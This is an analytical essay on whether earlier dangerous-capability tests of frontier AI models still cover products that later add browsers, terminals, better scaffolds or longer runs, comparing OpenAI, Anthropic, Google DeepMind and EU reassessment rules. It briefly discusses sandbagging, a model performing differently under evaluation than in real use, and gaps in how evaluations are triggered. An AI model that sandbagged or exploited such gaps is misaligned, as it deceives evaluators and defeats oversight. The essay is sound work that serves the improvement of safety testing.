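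The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* addresses scaffolds more directly, though with software engineering tasks. The institute compared the strongest model in a simple scaffold with the strongest agent built by outside developers. The advantage of the better scaffolds peaked in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40%. By the institute's latest tests in 2025, the gap had begun to narrow. The institute doesn't claim to know why. Newer models may need less help, but the benchmark may also have become too easy, or scaffold developers may not have caught up with the newest models.

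In 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular gave models far longer runs than evaluators usually allow. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Runs with the larger budget cost about $10 on average. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to models' scores, and newer models gained more than older ones. AISI used compaction to make such long runs possible, and says it can't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

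Estimates of how long a task a model can handle depend heavily on the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this by the time a skilled person would need for cyber tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, the figure rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. AISI still uses the smaller budget because newer models otherwise succeed so often that it can't calculate a time, but it acknowledges that this budget and its simple scaffold both lead it to underestimate what models can do.

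A better model can still improve results more than a longer run. On simulated computer networks, AISI found that using ten times as many tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the person running the model. With a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, while Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed an average of 9.8.

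Biology has fewer such comparisons. *SpatialBench* (2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on a harmless kind of laboratory work: analysing data about where biological activity occurs in tissue. The model scored 38.4% in a basic scaffold, 48.1% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and 61.7% in a specialised agent from Latch. The gains were mostly on tasks that required many steps and some programming. AISI also credits tools with considerable progress in biological design, but its published charts follow successive models that all had tools, so they don't show how any one model would have performed without tools.

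### Comparisons that found little or no gain

METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, usually runs models in two general-purpose scaffolds. ReAct is a basic loop of tool calls and results. Triframe has several copies of the model propose and rate actions, then executes the best one. Critics suspected that these scaffolds made METR's results too low, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put much more work into their own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, and optimised them for their own models.

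METR (2026) compared scaffolds by running Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe. For each combination, it estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. To estimate the uncertainty, METR drew thousands of random samples from its results and repeated the comparison in each. Claude Code produced a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost exactly a tie. Codex produced a longer one than Triframe in only 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe, METR's own scaffold, but is not statistically significant.

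METR looked for faults that might explain the result. It read the runs in which the company scaffolds did much worse, and rescored some correct answers that its software had rejected because of a stray space or line break. It also raised Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million, and the estimate barely changed. Earlier trials with other models had found no major improvement either. METR thinks better prompting might still help the company scaffolds moderately, and a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do better in it.

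Part of the explanation may be that Claude Code and Codex are designed for work with a human present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more, even though no user was present. METR also compared only working scaffolds, in which the agent could already act and see the results. Its finding is therefore evidence against a more polished scaffold adding much, but it can't show what happens when a model gains access to a terminal for the first time.

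*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) comes closer to a test of extra tools. It ran three models on 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds. One scaffold offered a single tool for running commands and stopped any command after 30 seconds. The other two added tools for reading, searching and editing files, and had no such time limit. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for models and 0.3% for scaffolds. One model, Inkling, was an exception, scoring 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one of the richer scaffolds than in the other two scaffolds. A command line can already read, search and edit files, which may be why tools dedicated to those jobs added so little.

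The same pattern appears outside programming. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on investment banking work in three scaffolds. The choice of scaffold had only a modest effect on the quality of the results, and no scaffold was best for both models. The scaffold had a large effect on how long the work took, but that affects ease of use rather than capability.

Longer runs don't always help either, even in cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found in a joint testing exercise that a much larger token budget barely helped one model on Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found uneven gains from higher spending on Cybench and negligible gains on defensive investigations. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) found that going from 30 to 60 minutes per task helped substantially, and from 60 to 90 less so.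 AISI, which reports some of the largest gains from long runs, found none on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where every model levelled off within its usual budget.

Older models seem to have depended more on their scaffolds, at least for programming. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collected published scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software. GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33.6% to 53.6%. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%. The scores come from different teams and the last range combines two models, so the pattern is suggestive at best, though it fits the convergence that AISI observed.

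Switching scaffolds can also change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026). In a dangerous-capability evaluation, if a model solves the one task that had blocked an attack but now fails an easy one, the average stays the same while the risk goes up. A developer that relies on a null result should therefore check the individual tasks as well as the total.

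### Converting gains into training compute

Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare, because seven points may be a much larger improvement on one test than on another. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement.

The researcher takes a model trained with an amount of computation C and measures its performance without the enhancement, then with it. The researcher then estimates C′, the training computation that a model without the enhancement would need to match the enhanced one. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ divided by C.

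Suppose that every tenfold increase in training computation adds 10 points on some benchmark, and that a new tool adds 7 points. Since 7 points is 7/10 of the gain from a tenfold increase, a model without the tool would need 10^0.7, or about five, times the training computation to do as well.

The answer depends heavily on how much scores rise with training computation. If a tenfold increase in computation added only 5 points, the tool's 7-point gain would be equivalent to using 10 to the power of 1.4, or about 25, times the computation. If it added 20 points, the gain would be equivalent to using a little over twice the computation. The formula also assumes that scores rise steadily as computation grows, which stops being true as they approach 100%.

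Davidson and colleagues worked from published scores rather than running their own experiments. Often they could estimate only a minimum gain, by finding a case where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it. Toolformer, for example, was a small language model with access to a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It outperformed GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation. The compute-equivalent gain on those questions was therefore above 20, but as with WebGPT, that figure includes the effect of extra training.

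Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. The researchers had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the whole set gave a fair idea of the typical size. They also warned that a gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make an enhancement as useful overall as five times the training. The survey dates from 2023, when models were much weaker and many couldn't do arithmetic reliably without help. Its figures are evidence that tools have raised capability a lot, but they can't serve as a multiplier for a model released today.

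### Why gains differ between tasks and models

A tool helps most when it supplies something the task needs and the model lacks. This explains why a calculator helped Toolformer and why looking up theorems helped Google's system. It may also explain why Claude Opus 4.5 gained nothing measurable from Claude Code on METR's tasks but gained about ten points from it on biological data, and another 14 from Latch's specialised agent. The baselines also differed, since METR compared Claude Code with a scaffold it already used for its own measurements.

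Longer runs help when the model can check whether it has succeeded. AISI suggests that this is why gains are large in programming, cybersecurity and mathematics, where an agent can run its code or verify its answer, and small where feedback is weak or missing. Gains also depend on the length of the task. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A tight token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and raising it makes no difference to short ones.

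Adding tools can even make a model perform worse. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which the software company Vercel raised an agent's success rate from 80% to 100% by cutting its tools from 15 to 2. It also found a 9.5-point difference between two scaffolds running Claude Opus 4.5, but the difference can't be attributed to a particular component because different teams built the scaffolds and they differed in many ways.

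A scaffold that suits one model may not suit another. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models on scientific tasks in both Claude Code and Codex, and neither scaffold was consistently better. *Mingbird* (2026) cites Starace's comparison of five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. In that comparison, the choice of scaffold changed a single model's score by up to 28 points.

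Even successive versions of one model may respond differently to a change of scaffold. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) measured how well four models followed banking rules in five scaffolds. This is a test of behaviour rather than capability. The choice of scaffold clearly affected DeepSeek's V4 Flash but had no detectable effect on V4.1 Flash. The overall evidence that scaffolds affected the models differently fell just short of statistical significance, but it is still a reason for caution about applying a model's result to its successor.

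### From a higher score to a greater threat

Puzzles and games are more forgiving than the real world. ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize says the benchmark doesn't represent the complexity of real environments. An agent can tell when it has solved a security puzzle, and the evaluator can usually reset the puzzle after a failure. Wei and colleagues distinguish such cases from systems that keep a record of an attacker's actions and may respond by blocking further attempts. Repeated attempts help much less against those systems, so the methods that brought the largest gains in their study are the least likely to transfer. In a biology laboratory, a mistake may take days to show up, and by then the materials may be used up.

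Most serious threats also require several steps, and a tool may improve a step that wasn't the attacker's main obstacle. Suppose a harmful project has three independent steps with success rates of 80%, 50% and 5%, so the chance of completing all three is 2%. A tool that raises the middle step to 75% would produce an impressive benchmark result but raise the overall chance only to 3%. If the tool instead raised the last step to 50%, the overall chance would be 20%. AISI found a harmless version of this problem in its biological design tests, where models with tools had learned to retrieve the necessary information but still struggled to complete a design from start to finish.

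How much a gain matters also depends on how close the model is to a threshold. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold. The task matters too, and a two-point gain on the step that limits an attacker may deserve more attention than a forty-point gain on a puzzle game.

Benchmarks can also underestimate what an attacker would achieve. Wei and colleagues deliberately used a very small budget and allowed no outside help. They note that real attackers could add web browsing, study the agent's failures and correct its instructions by hand, or use more advanced training methods. Their 40% improvement is therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate of what a determined group could do with the same model.

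## Whether earlier tests already cover the new tools

The case for new testing fails if the developer's earlier tests already reached the level of capability that the new tools provide. Developers have good reason to say this sometimes happens, because a dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to find out what a determined attacker could get from a model, and few determined attackers would do without a browser or a terminal.

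Suppose a company tests a model in January, using a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. The testers give it a terminal, web access and the best scaffold they can find, and let it run for a long time. It still falls well short of the score that would suggest a dangerous level of capability. In June the company puts the same weights into a consumer product with a browser. The product refuses dangerous requests, blocks some websites and stops after an hour. According to the coverage argument, the testers could have got the model to do anything a customer can get it to do in the product, because their set-up was less restricted. The product must therefore be below the threshold as well, and a new test would only confirm it.

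Its weak point is the phrase "could have". With the same kinds of tools, neither the testers nor the product can score above the model's ceiling, but the product can still score higher than the testers did if its builders found a better way to use the model. The January test therefore doesn't limit the product directly. The company also needs a safety margin between the test score and the threshold. If the testers' score fell short of the ceiling by less than that margin, the ceiling is below the threshold, and so is any score the product can reach.

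The narrower the margin, the closer testers must get to the model's maximum capability for the argument to hold. Nobody can measure that maximum, so developers have to judge how close the tests came by how much effort went into them.

### What the frameworks ask of testers

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, says that during elicitation, testers should look for the score a motivated bad actor could probably reach through fine-tuning, prompting or extra computation. Otherwise, someone may discover a new technique after a wide release that shows the model lacked sufficient safeguards.

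OpenAI comes close to writing the coverage argument into its Preparedness Framework. The framework says tests should approximate everything the attacker in OpenAI's threat model could extract from a model. Testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". How far they go depends on the access outsiders will have, so testers should also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. A footnote adds that when OpenAI fine-tunes or shrinks a model that stayed below the High threshold, the new version will ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly. The footnote doesn't mention tools, but a developer could apply the same reasoning to them.

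Anthropic's approach was more forward-looking in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025 and which version 3 has since replaced. The company asked whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Testers had to assume that attackers might get round the safeguards or steal the weights, so they tested models without the training that makes them harmless. They also had to consider the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting a realistic attacker could use. At a minimum, they would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.

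The same policy required testers to explain why a model got the results it did, and to check that those results reflected its capabilities rather than a fault in the test. This matters for tests with tools, because a model that can hack may still fail if its terminal is broken.

Under Anthropic's wording, the original assessment was supposed to cover all but surprising progress in scaffolds. A browser in a consumer app is hardly surprising, so a company with this policy could say that its original assessment had already allowed for one.

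Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar clause, under which testers "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", where inference compute means the computation a model uses while it works on a task. They aim to assess both the model and the systems that people will probably build with it. The words "seek" and "appropriate" give the company a lot of discretion. Still, Google DeepMind's testers are meant to consider future products, whereas OpenAI's are meant to use the best scaffold that exists on the day of the test. Tests under the Anthropic and Google DeepMind clauses are therefore more likely to cover a product launched a year later, provided that the testers predicted such products well.

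### A lower bound on capability

OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use and misuse, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. This rules out the simplest form of the argument that earlier tests already cover new tools. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, repeats the lower-bound position. Davidson and colleagues had already recommended in 2023 reading test results the same way and testing models with the best enhancements available.

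A lower bound can still be useful. If 60% would be worrying, a model that scores 10% would need a true ceiling six times its measured score to change the conclusion, while a small improvement would be enough for one that scores 55%. OpenAI says it accounts for this uncertainty in its assessments, watches for new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed. In the later document, it adds that it includes "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether to accept a risk.

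OpenAI explains that some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score doesn't prove that it has. The automated tests measure stand-ins for the real danger, so a model might do well on them and still be of little use to an attacker. They are therefore most informative when the score is low. But the lower-bound problem also matters most for low scores, because better elicitation might have raised them. A company that uses the coverage argument is relying on these low scores.

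### When the test scaffold gets old

The best scaffold "presently available" may be mediocre a year later. Davidson and colleagues found several enhancements that built on or replaced earlier ones. An agent scaffold called LATS outperformed three predecessors. Another system generates many answers to a mathematics problem and uses a checker to pick the most promising. Training the checker on individual steps of reasoning, instead of final answers alone, improved results by about 8 percentage points.

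The problem is worse when the new scaffold is the developer's own product. If the developer has spent months tuning a scaffold that it launches in June, that scaffold could be the best one available at the time, and no test run in January can have used it.

Anthropic's clause has a related gap. Anthropic used "widely accessible" to mean enhancements within reach of a moderately resourced group, without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. A leading company's own agent scaffold may need both, in which case testers could have left it out of the January assessment and still followed the policy. But once the company launches the scaffold in a product, anyone with a subscription can use it, including the moderately resourced group that the policy was about. The launch would be an advance in widely accessible enhancements, though it would be odd for the company to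 call that advance surprising.

A developer can argue, however, that the easy gains have already been made. Davidson and colleagues thought that some enhancements were probably one-time gains. An example is majority voting, in which a model produces many answers and submits the most common. They also suspected that returns diminish as more enhancements are applied to the same task, though they had too little data to check. METR's 2026 comparison supports the developer's argument, since developers' own scaffolds did no better than METR's general-purpose ones. The results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken it, since a scaffold that preserved the model's reasoning did far better than one that discarded it.

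A test's age alone is therefore a weak reason to discard it. A much better reason is that the old scaffold had a specific weakness that the new one fixes, such as poor memory or a tight limit on running time. The developer usually knows about these weaknesses because it built or chose both scaffolds.

### Testers who try less hard than users

In its evaluation report on the Claude 3 models, Anthropic said it had probably "substantially under-elicited" their capabilities. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post about the October 2024 revision of the company's policy, quotes the admission at length. Anthropic wrote that better prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning could have raised the model's capabilities "quite substantially". It said its prompts and scaffolds were probably far from optimal, especially in tests concerning biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and that the method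 used to stop the model from refusing might have damaged or hidden its capabilities. Anthropic later acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

The coverage argument holds only if the earlier tests used a model that doesn't refuse and a strong scaffold, and Anthropic acknowledged that its tests had fallen short on both. The post's writer therefore rejected the company's claim that there was little risk of substantial under-elicitation. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy conceded in the comments that there had been significant under-elicitation, but said the model was so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to bring it past them. The writer had already said much the same in the post.

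The two sides disagreed about the quality of the tests but reached the same conclusion, because both relied on the margin between the model's capabilities and the threshold. This is probably the most defensible version of the coverage argument, but it was easier to make about a model from early 2024 than it is now. The same tests, with the same faults, would be much weaker evidence about a model close to a threshold.

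There is no agreed answer to how much effort testers should put into improving a model's score. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* leaves the question open, noting that there is always some further way to improve the score. To be safe, testers could put in more high-quality effort than any attacker would, but the paper considers this probably too conservative and a poor use of time that could go into other safety work.

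Google DeepMind accepts in its framework that other people may put significantly more effort into eliciting a model's capabilities than the company puts into assessing them, and concludes that its evaluations have to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than its own staff, so it can also judge a model by how much it speeds up their work. The argument that earlier tests already cover new tools is unusually strong in that field, because a company whose engineers use a model every day with the best internal tools has been eliciting its research skills for months before customers get a simpler version. The company has no staff doing the same with biological weapons, so the argument is weaker there.

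A model might also hold back during the test. OpenAI calls this sandbagging, which it defines as performing significantly differently in an evaluation than under real conditions. OpenAI says testers could respond by finding an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging, or by using a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried. The coverage argument lacks such a bound elsewhere. If testers could produce a credible one for every evaluation, the dispute about later tools would mostly be resolved.

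### Tools that were missing from the test

The coverage argument holds only if the testers had every tool the product has. If they had only a terminal and the product adds a laboratory robot, even a wide margin doesn't help. A company judges whether its margin is wide enough from the gains that better scaffolds produced in the past, which don't predict what a model can do with a different kind of tool.

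Most launches are less clear-cut. One tool can often replace another. For example, a model can read and edit files through a command line instead of separate file tools. A terminal with an open internet connection can also fetch web pages, but it can't easily do everything a visual browser does, such as click through a website that only works with a mouse. A developer could check whether each tool in the product has a match in the test that did the same job at least as well. The old result still applies if every tool has a match; otherwise, the developer knows which tools to examine.

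Permissions need the same comparison. A model can do more in a product whose browser can log in to a user's accounts than in a test where the browser could only read public pages. Testers often work on sealed networks for good reasons, but the consumer product may then give the model more access than the test did, even though it is more restricted in every other respect.

Google DeepMind's clause could close some of this gap, because it directs testers to the systems people will probably build. But it depends on a forecast, and a team that tests a model in January may not know what the product team will want in June, or the company may change its plans. OpenAI's rule that elicitation should match the expected level of access has the same limitation.

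OpenAI's commitment to document why it accepts a model's risks could make such gaps easier to spot. The documentation includes foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. A useful entry would list the tools, permissions and running times tested, and state that OpenAI will reconsider whether the risks are acceptable if a product goes beyond them. Staff who later added a tool could then check it against the list in minutes. OpenAI doesn't say that its records are this specific.

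### Margins that outsiders can't check

According to Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and treated an evaluation threshold as met if the model passed at least half of the tasks. Anthropic described these figures as conservative, with a safety buffer included. The caution is mostly in the 10% figure, because a model that completes a task one time in ten isn't yet much use to an attacker but might be after some improvement to its scaffold.

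In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the Anthropic employee explained the idea using two lines. The red line is the dangerous capability itself. The yellow line is the test score beyond which the company can no longer rule that capability out, and it should be lower. Another commenter pointed out that this is hard to do with a small test, such as Anthropic's five-task evaluation of autonomy. If the five were a fair sample of the tasks that defined the red line, a model that could do half of all such tasks would pass two or fewer of the five half the time, by chance. The commenter thought that the generous rule for passing a task might make up for this. Without such a rule, a test of that size couldn't have distinguished a model on the red line from one comfortably below it.

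More recent policies describe margins without giving their size. OpenAI refers to "appropriate safety margins" and Google DeepMind to a "safety buffer". Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level of capability before the next full assessment. If a model reaches an alert threshold, the company may update the threshold if it judges that the risks are acceptable and the critical level is still distant. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, but outsiders who can't see the numbers can't tell whether the company is correcting the threshold or would move it whenever a model reached it.

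*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. One criterion was whether a policy describes how the company accounts for post-training enhancements when it assesses capabilities. The best score was 50%, and six companies got zero. The companies did better on justifying how hard they try to elicit capabilities in testing, where the best score was 90%, though five still got zero.

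The study covers documents, so a company with a low score may do more in private. But companies also make the coverage argument to the public, and an outsider needs the model's test score, the threshold and the expected gain from the new tools to check it. Few policies give even the threshold. Stelling and colleagues also rated companies on whether they define thresholds with numbers, and none scored above 25%.

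The companies can fairly reply that a single published margin might suggest a precision that nobody has. Anthropic admitted that the effect of future enhancements is very difficult to estimate and that its forecasts of them were informal. It had no metric for the impact of improved elicitation and measured accumulated improvements in months instead. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold based on the totality of the evidence, which can include expert judgement and laboratory studies. Still, a rough range with an explanation would be more useful to outsiders than an adjective.

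### A worked example of a margin

All the figures in this example are invented. A company decides in advance that a score of 60% on its set of cyberattack tasks would indicate that a model may have reached the company's capability threshold. In January a model scores 35% with the best scaffold available. Later scaffolds raised past models' original scores by 5 to 20 percentage points. In June the company launches an agent product with the same weights and kinds of tools as in the January test.

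The margin is 25 points. Even if the new scaffold brings the largest gain the company has seen, the score rises to 55%, which is still below 60%, so the company can rely on the January test.

Now suppose the model had scored 45% in January. The margin would be only 15 points, and past gains have been larger, so the new scaffold might bring the score to 50% or to 65%.

| January score | Margin | After a 5-point gain | After a 20-point gain | Does the old test still cover the product? |
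|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 25 points | 40% | 55% | Yes |
| 40% | 20 points | 45% | 60% | No, because the largest gain reaches the indicator |
| 45% | 15 points | 50% | 65% | No, because a gain of 15 points is enough |

At 45%, the old test can't show whether the product is dangerous, so the company needs to measure how much the new scaffold adds. If the gain is 5 points, the product is still below the indicator.

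Even at 35%, the conclusion depends on the size of the test. With 100 tasks, a score of 35% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The true figure could be 44%, and a 20-point gain would then take it to 64%. With 400 tasks, the margin of error is just under 5 points, and the worst case stays slightly below 60%. Assuming the worst for both the error and the gain is cautious, but if a company does so, the uncertainty from a small test can use up most of its safety margin.

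The range of past gains also has to be measured from the right baseline. If the company had calculated its range of 5 to 20 points by comparing good scaffolds with very basic ones, the January score would already include most of that gain, because the testers used a good scaffold. Adding it again would count it twice and make the product look more dangerous than it is. A range taken from older models may also be too low for a new one, because larger models often gain more from enhancements.

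Combined changes are harder to judge. Suppose the June product has a better scaffold and also runs for much longer, and each change alone would raise the score by 15 points. Adding the two gains would raise the score from 35% to 65%. The true score is probably lower if returns diminish, but nobody knows by how much. A company in that position would do better to test the combination than to estimate its effect from the separate gains.

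### Models already close to a threshold

In this example, a model at 58% has almost no margin to support the coverage argument. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a way to handle such cases without arguing over a few percentage points. Under version 2.2 of its policy, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having passed it. The company expected that there might be a substantial period when it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk. OpenAI reports that it has likewise treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that they had reached it. For example, it rated ChatGPT agent High in biology as a precaution.

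Once a company treats a model as over a threshold, a new browser can't push it over that threshold. The question is then whether new tools could push it over the next one. Anthropic's policy called for a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model was far enough below the next threshold. The company could again argue that earlier tests cover the new tools, with a new and perhaps much wider margin. A model that OpenAI treats as High in biology may be a long way from completing the whole cycle of making a biological threat without human help. If so, better search tools wouldn't overturn the earlier finding about the Critical threshold, but a connection to laboratory equipment might.

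The precaution also leaves the company relying on its safeguards, and January's capability score can't show that they will work with a browser attached.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers may need smaller safety buffers if they watch how people enhance a model and can step in, for example by restricting a feature or limiting how often someone can use it. A company can't take these steps once it has released a model's weights, so the buffer at the time of release has to cover everything that anyone will later attach to the model.

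## What the frameworks say triggers a new assessment

A developer has to test again only if a policy or law requires it, even when its safety margin has run out. Some policies require a new assessment after certain events, such as a launch that makes an old report out of date. Others require assessments on a schedule, regardless of what the company has released since the last one. OpenAI relies mostly on events. Anthropic started with a schedule and now relies more on its own judgement of how much a model has improved.

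The table compares two OpenAI documents, two versions of Anthropic's policy, and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Document | Events that call for an assessment or update | Timing | Does it name added tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | A new frontier model for external release; an agentic system that is a "substantial increase in the capability frontier"; a significant change in deployment that makes a report "no longer reasonably applicable"; an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability | No fixed interval | No, but it gives "significant new features" as an example |
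| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks has been "materially undermined" | A decision every six months on whether to update the report, for the most capable models | No, but it mentions "integrations" |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Essentially the same grounds | An update every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Yes |
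| Anthropic, policy version 2 (2024) | Fourfold growth in effective compute | Six months of accumulated post-training enhancements | No, but enhancements can include tools |
| Anthropic, policy version 3.4 (2026) | Public release of a "significantly more capable" model; internal use of a model with significantly greater risks | A Risk Report every three to six months | No |

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

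Section 3.2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment that has a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. A Safeguards Report lists the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, and the evidence that those protections work. A separate Capabilities Report contains the results of the dangerous-capability evaluations.

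Because the condition applies to deployments, OpenAI can't exclude an agent product just because the model's weights haven't changed. But the framework doesn't require a new assessment if the model is so far below every threshold that no browser could plausibly bring it close, or if it is already over the High threshold in biology and the existing Safeguards Report still addresses the risks at that level. A new tool is therefore most likely to trigger a new assessment for a model just below a threshold, or for one above it whose safeguards depended on the model not having that tool.

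OpenAI has to judge what is plausible before it has measured the new product. It can use the margin described earlier. If the warning level is 60%, it is hard to raise a model's score from 35% past that level with a better scaffold, but it may not be hard from 45%. "Plausible" is a lower standard than "likely", so real doubt should bring a product under the framework. But OpenAI doesn't put a number on "plausible", and two careful people could disagree about the model at 45%.

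OpenAI then gives four examples of covered deployments, but doesn't make clear whether they are automatic triggers. It calls them examples "of such covered deployments", which suggests that each still has to meet the opening condition. Yet one example is every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, with no mention of capability. If the examples are automatic triggers, a major new feature that makes a report out of date is enough to require an assessment. If they are only illustrations, OpenAI could decline to assess a product with such a feature on the grounds that it has no plausible chance of reaching a threshold.

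OpenAI's example that most obviously fits an agent product is an agentic system that substantially increases "the capability frontier", including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use. OpenAI doesn't say whether it means its own frontier or the whole industry's, but either way the example fits poorly with a product built on an older or cheaper model. Such a product could be far better than the same model in a chat window and still be worse than the company's best system. It could also help many novices, which is what OpenAI's High threshold in biology is about, without moving the frontier.

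A product like that is more likely to fall under the example about "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model". OpenAI's illustrations are enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding "significant new features". The first two are drastic because they let outsiders alter the model itself, so a company could argue that a new feature must be similarly important to count. The change must also make the Capabilities Report or the Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applicable. A browser that doesn't change the capability score can therefore still bring a product under the framework if it defeats a safeguard.

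OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every covered model before deployment. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper work, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. The framework makes no exception for launches that make only the Safeguards Report out of date. Taken literally, it requires the full set of automated evaluations even then, which is probably more than such a launch needs, although OpenAI designed them to be easy to repeat.

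### Footnote 6 and doubtful cases

The remaining example covers incremental updates and distilled models (small models trained to imitate a larger one) that show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". OpenAI attached footnote 6 to this example. That footnote is the rule mentioned earlier, under which models derived from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures. A developer would have to go beyond the rule's wording to apply it to tools, because it covers only distilling, fine-tuning and quantizing a model (storing its weights less precisely to save memory) and refers to safety measures rather than tests.

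The word "unexpectedly" is awkward in this example because OpenAI can be surprised by a gain only if someone has already run tests to measure it. The example also excludes large gains that everyone expected, and companies usually expect a new tool to help. Such gains could still meet the opening condition.

If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and the chair makes any final decisions the group needs. The leadership decides whether to deploy a model and can do so without the group's participation. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

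The framework doesn't say who has to notice that it might apply to a launch and bring the question to the group. An employee who thinks the company has broken the policy can report it, but a product manager who sincerely regards a connector as a minor feature may never raise the question. Outsiders would have trouble spotting such a case, because OpenAI promises to publish its results only for "major deployments". If it considered a browser launch and decided that the framework didn't apply, it wouldn't have to disclose that decision.

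The framework dates from April 2025, three months before ChatGPT agent. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The company does not appear to have published a successor by mid-November. It rated Astra under the existing framework in September, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* shows it still using the High and Critical ratings on 5 November. OpenAI had said in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update.

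### Report updates under European and Californian law

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework for legal compliance, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own approach. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework has a lower threshold, which includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, which the older framework leaves to other policies. A tool could therefore significantly change the risk under the newer framework but not under the older one.

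For models covered by the EU AI Act, OpenAI commits to completing a risk assessment and then updating its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting the model's risks. OpenAI gives three examples: further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, uses or "integrations into OpenAI's systems" that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. Added tools could count as integrations, but OpenAI doesn't mention them.

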